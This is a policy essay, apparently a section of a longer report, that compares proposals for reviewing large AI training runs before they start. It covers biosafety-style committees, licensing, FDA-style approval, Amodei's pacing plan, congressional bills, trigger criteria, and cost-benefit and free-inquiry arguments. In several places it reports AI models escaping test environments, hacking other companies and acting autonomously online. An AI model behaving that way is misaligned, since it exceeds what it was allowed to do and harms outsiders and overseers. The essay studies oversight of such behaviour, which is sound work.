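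## Proposals to approve large training runs before they start

China's measures leave a company to make the first judgment about whether its own training run is risky, while American proposals would let someone else make that judgment, or at least overrule it. Scholars have suggested committees and licenses since the 2010s, and in late 2026 members of Congress and the head of Anthropic published plans. Most of the 2026 plans would let a reviewer block a model's release, but few would let anyone stop its training.

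### A biosafety committee for AI

Before 2019, many people had called for a board to review AI research, but few had said how it should work. In *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, Jordan (2019), a scholar of public administration, asked whether one board could judge everything from language software to superintelligence, whether boards should be local, national or international, and whether they should be able to stop research. She recommended a committee modeled on institutional biosafety committees, with some features of institutional review boards and animal care committees, and closer review for riskier projects.

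The IBC is a sensible model because it protects people outside the experiment and can review work that has no research subject. An AI version might let a student register a program that recognizes bird songs and start work the same day, but have the full committee discuss an agent trained to break into computers. Many universities also know how to run such a committee. Jordan counted 1,362 registered IBCs in September 2019, compared with 11,913 IRBs.

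Most companies need an institutional biosafety committee only if they take NIH money, so an AI committee required on the same terms would miss the largest training runs. If a law required every AI developer to have a committee, a company's committee would be judging a project its employer depends on, as happens in China. Members of either kind of committee would also have no equivalent of the risk groups biologists use to classify pathogens, which are based on long experience with infections.

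Jordan also cites the law scholar Ryan Calo, who in 2014 proposed a Federal Robotics Commission to govern research on "software that can harm". Risk alone would trigger oversight, but almost any software can harm someone, so the commission would have needed a narrower test.

### Licensing developers like laboratories or drug makers

Another approach is to license the developer. In *Catching bugs*, Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) studied the select agent program as a precedent because it covers research as well as finished products and binds private companies. A laboratory must register, pass an inspection, and have plans for security, safety and accidents. It must get its registration amended before it works with another listed agent. Under a similar system, an AI developer might need a license to train any model above a certain size, and an amendment to train a more dangerous kind.

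Anderson-Samways and Acharya found some evidence that the program works. By 2016 the government had suspended or revoked about 10 laboratories' permission to use select agents. About 300 laboratories were registered that year. By late 2021 the government had also prevented about 10 hazardous experiments. These figures show that inspectors found violations and that officials sometimes refused permission, but they don't measure how many accidents this prevented. The three former officials interviewed for the study thought registration was very effective, but they had worked with the program.

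The program's main weakness is that its list misses pathogens nobody has made yet. Canada also has a list, but it licenses other potentially dangerous pathogen research too, and applicants must assess the risks and plan how to control them. Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommend a similar mix for AI, with checklists for well-understood hazards and case-by-case assessment for the rest. They concede that case-by-case assessment is very difficult when the risks are highly uncertain, and that governments might have to slow development until the methods improve. They also note that governments have struggled to hire AI experts, who would have to do the inspections.

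Drug regulation focuses on the product. An American company that has tested a new drug on animals must send its plans to the FDA before giving the drug to people, and the agency has 30 days to object. The company then runs larger and larger trials and may sell the drug only if the FDA approves the results. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this "approval regulation", in which the regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. Under a similar system, an AI developer might train a small model, show the regulator how it behaves, and ask permission to train one ten times larger.

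Carpenter and Ezell think a simple version of drug-style approval would fit frontier AI badly. A drug regulator knows which molecule it is judging and where to look for most harms, such as liver damage. Trials on many patients let it estimate how often those harms occur. A general-purpose model is harder to define as a product, partly because several companies may help build and adapt it. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of its worst effects either. Carpenter and Ezell expect that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems.

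They also suggest that approval may work best in an industry with few companies, because a regulator can keep track of them. Frontier training meets this condition because few companies can pay for a run like Grok 4's, but almost anyone can afford to run an agent experiment.

### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in September 2026 and two months later outlined legislation to achieve it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases the outline on five principles: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the whole field. The legislation would let the government block risky training. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

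The embedded evaluators would have access similar to employees', so they could presumably read the plan for a training run before it begins. Anthropic has already started working with some evaluators voluntarily. An evaluator could object early to a careless plan, but she could stop the run only if a law or binding agreement gave her that power.

The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. A developer that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait before using it for AI research. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of 14 days. The company is also delaying the first stage of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January.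 Amodei says the 14-day wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks 14 days is hopelessly short. He imagines that once rapid self-improvement begins, AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months.

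A waiting period of any length ends on schedule no matter what anyone finds, so it is not a review. It reduces risk only if someone uses the time to test the model and can extend the wait.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

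Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, with independent organizations doing the checking. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Schiff had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organizations, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Republican Jay Obernolte co-led the original bill, which *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identifies as H.R. 9925. He has not formally joined the new version.

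The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says the act would include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs defends the proposal by pointing to models that have broken out of test environments and hacked other companies.

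The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that clearly affects training. Under it, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or what goes into developing them, which could include computing power. CAISI could also require human oversight of the work, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A company that stayed within these limits could apparently still start each training run without approval, even if it had carelessly left its test environments connected to the internet.

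Anthropic circulated its own, weaker bill in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the leaked draft, which would let the government block a model's release or use only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. This test could hardly apply before training, because a model that doesn't exist yet poses no imminent risk. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates objected.

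The table compares the main designs.

| Proposal | Trigger | Reviewer | Timing | What the reviewer could stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's committee | AI research, with more review for higher risk | A committee built like an IBC | Before the work begins | The project, if the committee had an IBC's powers |
| Select-agent-style license | High-risk development | Government inspectors | Before development and throughout | The developer's permission to do the work |
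| Drug-style approval | A model of a regulated kind | A government agency | Before each major step | The next step |
| Amodei's outline | Frontier development | Outside testers, embedded evaluators and the government | During development and before some internal uses | Risky training; early use of a model for AI research |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Government evaluators inside companies | Before internal use and release | Release; growth beyond set limits |
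| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Independent organizations and the government | Before release | Release |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Advanced models | Independent organizations and the government | Mainly once there is a model to evaluate | A model the government finds dangerous |

As of December 4, 2026, none of the three bills was law. The SAFE AI Act was only a discussion draft, which its sponsors released on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. A new Congress begins in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. If the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but the emergency power would be available almost immediately.

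### Four triggers and four projects

The law must specify which projects need review, whoever does the reviewing. Suppose a graduate student trains a small model to recognize bird songs, a company trains a frontier model, a university team trains a modest biology model on the genomes of viruses, and a researcher gives an existing model an email account and lets it work online unsupervised. A good rule would require review for all of these except the student's project.

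The easiest trigger to apply is the amount of computing used in training. For many models, a rough formula gives the number of arithmetic operations:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of pieces of training data

If the biology model has 7 billion weights and learns from 300 billion letters of DNA, its training takes about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 is nearly 800 times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a lower reporting threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The team's model and the first Evo model, which was about the same size, would both have fallen below that too. The email agent needs no new training, so a computing threshold would not apply to it.

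A threshold also becomes less effective as methods improve. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train now would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. An equally capable model would then fall below California's threshold. Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year, but the law would gradually cover more harmless models.

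Measured capability is closer than electricity use to what a regulator cares about, which is whether a model can help someone build a weapon. But nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it, so the company would have to forecast them from smaller models, or the reviewer would have to step in partway through training. The biology team has no accepted test for how dangerous its model is. The email agent might fall below every capability threshold and still send unwanted email to hundreds of strangers.

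A criterion based on autonomy, meaning how far a system acts without human approval, would cover the email agent. It could also cover a frontier run in which the model performs tasks by itself, as Alibaba's coding agent did. It would not cover the biology model, which produces sequences only when someone asks. It would cover some fairly safe work, such as an agent that works overnight repairing a copy of a program in a well-sealed test environment.

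A trigger based on access to live networks would exempt the sealed agent and cover the one with an email account. Researchers know before they start whether a system has a connection, and a reviewer can check. But if the rule covered any connection, the student would need approval to download bird recordings. A better trigger would cover only systems that can send messages or change things belonging to people who have not agreed to take part. Even this could cover a huge number of ordinary agents, so most would need a standing permission with conditions, such as a limit on outgoing messages.

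| Trigger | Small university model | Frontier run | Modest biology model | Cheap agent online | Known before the start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Leaves it alone | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it | Yes |
| Measured capability | Leaves it alone | Catches it, perhaps late | Catches it only with better tests | Often misses it | Only as a forecast |
| Autonomy | Leaves it alone | Catches it if the model acts during training | Misses it | Catches it | Mostly |
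| Access to live networks | Leaves it alone if downloads don't count | Catches it if the model has an outside connection | Misses it | Catches it | Yes |

No single trigger works for all four projects, but a law could cover the three risky ones by combining a high computing threshold, a check on outgoing network access, and a trigger for models trained on dangerous biological data. The bills in Congress concentrate on frontier models, so they probably wouldn't cover the biology team. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which might help a stranger harmed by the email agent, but only after the harm had occurred.

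### An argument for review based on risk

The case for extending review can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. Anyone who exposes people to serious risk without their consent owes them a check beforehand by somebody independent.
2. Some computational experiments expose people to serious risk without their consent.
3. Review would reduce that risk at an acceptable cost.

If all three are true, some computational experiments should have independent review before they begin.

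The duty to check has limits. Drivers put pedestrians at risk every day, and nobody approves each trip. But governments require advance permission for some activities that could hurt many people at once, such as running a nuclear plant or selling a new drug. The premise is therefore plausible if "serious" means harm on that scale.

The argument for outside approval may still apply to more than its supporters want. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines and hospitals. The update was a product rather than an experiment, and no law had required an outsider to approve it. The best response is to accept that the duty depends on the danger and not on whether the work counts as research. China's AI measures follow this approach by covering development as well as research. The duty also doesn't require a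 committee, and an inspector, a license or a safety standard might work better.

Some kinds of computational experiment expose people to more serious risk than others. Models have entered other organizations' systems during tests, and unreleased models have found weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on. These incidents show that an experiment can affect outsiders, but they killed no one, and an unwanted email is not a serious harm. The evidence for the gravest dangers, such as a model that helps someone start an epidemic, is limited to forecasts and partial findings such as the designed bacteriophages. That evidence justifies checking some experiments in advance, since the purpose is to prevent the first disaster, but it does not justify putting every agent experiment in the same class.

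The claim that review would help at an acceptable cost is the hardest to establish. Suppose an experiment has a probability *p* of causing damage *H*, review removes a share *r* of that risk, and the review costs *C*. On a simple calculation, review is worthwhile if

p × r × H > C

Training Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million. If a company's cost of capital is 10% a year, delaying a run of that size by 30 days would cost it about $4 million. If review reduced the chance of a disaster by a tenth, the delay would be justified when the chance without review was above 4% for a disaster causing $1 billion in damage, or above 0.04% for one causing $100 billion.

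These numbers are illustrative, and the cost could be far higher if expensive computers stood idle or a useful product arrived late. That is a reason to review the plan while the company is still preparing for the run, when a delay costs least. The largest uncertainty is *r*, because nobody has measured how much a committee reduces the danger of a training run. If *r* is close to zero, the review won't be worthwhile, however great the possible damage.

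### Delay without proof of benefit

Critics of IRBs doubt that review works even where it has existed for decades. In *Ethical Imperialism* (2010), the historian Zachary Schrag argues that federal officials extended rules designed for medicine to interviews and surveys without good evidence that social scientists were harming people. The law professor Carl Schneider argues in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that the system does more harm than good, because serious injuries to research subjects are rare and delays from review keep useful knowledge from patients. Simon Whitney, a physician and lawyer, makes a similar case about medical studies in *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023).

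In one well-known example, a program in Michigan hospitals gave intensive care staff a short checklist for inserting catheters, with steps such as washing their hands. Bloodstream infections fell by up to two-thirds. In 2007 the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) decided that the project had needed fuller ethics review, and the organizers stopped collecting data. After a public outcry, the agency let the work continue in 2008. The checklist involved little risk, and delaying its spread could have led to more deaths.

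AI safety research could suffer in the same way. A researcher who finds that a model can escape its test environment may need to run many variations of the experiment quickly to learn how. If each variation had to wait 30 days for a committee's approval, the model's developer might release it before anyone understood the flaw.

One reply is that much of this trouble came from basing review on whether a study has human subjects. The checklist project came under the rules for that reason, as do many of the interviews Schrag defends. Basing review on risk would have exempted most of this work. Reviewers could also approve a whole program of safety tests at once, with conditions on containment, so that researchers could change the details without seeking approval again.

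This does not answer the complaint about evidence. In 2011 Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 studies of American IRBs and found that boards often handled similar research differently, but that no study had measured how well the boards protected people. The evidence from Stanford's panel and the select agent program doesn't measure this either.

Schneider's critics can answer that review may have benefits no one has demonstrated, and that boards may prevent bad studies because researchers know they will have to submit them. But a government that wants to extend review should eventually test whether it helps. It could introduce the rule in stages, compare accidents and near misses in the reviewed work with those elsewhere, and let the rule expire if it makes no difference. Catastrophes are too rare for this comparison, but escapes from test environments may be common enough.

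### Freedom of inquiry

The law professor Philip Hamburger compares IRBs to the licensing of the press, because both require permission before someone may seek or spread knowledge. The comparison might seem even stronger for computing, where an experiment can consist of writing a program and running it on one's own machine. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption software. A government that can refuse permission to train a model could use that power against ideas it dislikes, and China's rules on models that influence public opinion show how this might happen.

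Freedom to investigate does not normally include freedom to experiment on other people's property. A programmer may have the right to publish a computer worm's code, but not to release the worm into a hospital's network. A rule that requires approval when a run has outgoing network access therefore restricts little that deserves protection as free inquiry.

The reply is less convincing for the biology model, which stays on the team's own computers and can hurt people only through what someone later does with its designs. Stopping its training means suppressing knowledge before anyone has it. The risk may sometimes justify this, but a law should specify which dangers are grounds for refusal, require written reasons for each refusal, and let researchers appeal to someone other than the committee that refused them.

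### Risks that nobody can estimate

A committee could also have to guess which training runs are dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell describe AI's harms as deeply uncertain, meaning that people do not know the probabilities and may not even know the possible outcomes. Anderson-Samways and Acharya report that informed experts disagree even about pathogens that somebody might engineer, and biologists have studied pathogens for much longer than anyone has studied large models. If reviewers cannot tell a dangerous training run from a safe one, they could give the public false confidence by approving runs or stop harmless work by refusing them.

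Reviewers can often be useful without estimating the probability of harm. For example, they could have questioned the outside connection of Alibaba's coding agent without foreseeing what the agent would do. A committee can ask for logs, a way to stop the run, a plan for dangerous discoveries, and tests at set points during training. The 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA also relied on such precautions.

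These questions help most with accidents during an experiment and much less with deciding whether anyone should build a more capable model at all. A reviewer would have little basis for a yes-or-no answer to that, and the choice between faster progress and lower risk is partly political. That choice may belong with elected officials, who could set a general limit, as the SAFE AI Act would allow, instead of leaving the decision to each committee.

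### Capture by the companies

Regulation can end up serving the companies it is meant to control. A costly approval process could protect large developers from competition, because they can afford lawyers and safety staff more easily than small ones. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. In October 2025, a year before Amodei published them, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

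Safety advocates fear that companies will capture regulation by weakening it. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's leaked draft bill served its business interests and could have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The draft would also have let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, though an evaluator who wants to be hired again might still hesitate to report bad results.

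Lawmakers can reduce both dangers by setting a high computing threshold, which spares small companies, and by using government evaluators, who do not depend on developers for their fees. The select agent program shows that federal inspectors can handle a technical field. Hiring is an obstacle, though, because the people best able to judge a frontier run can usually earn more by working on one. The industry is easy to watch because it has few companies, but this also makes it easier for them to influence the regulator. Publishing decisions and the reasons for them would help outsiders notice such influence, although some details would have to stay secret.

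### Work that moves abroad

If approval is slow in one country, researchers can train their models in another. The modest biology team could rent computers overseas and start the same week. A less careful government might welcome the work, and the first country would lose both the research and any chance to supervise it. Amodei opposes a general pause partly for this reason, since he does not want authoritarian states to take the lead.

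A frontier run is harder to move abroad because it needs a vast supply of chips and electricity. Amodei would combine domestic rules with limits on chip exports and an effort to coordinate with China on safety. A company that moved its research to mainland China might also need approval there from an ethics committee, possibly its own. The threat of relocation is therefore weaker for the largest runs than for small biology models, for which checking DNA orders may be more practical.

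Moving abroad would also do little to help the researcher with the email agent. Its messages can still reach strangers in the country she left, and email providers there can still block her account.
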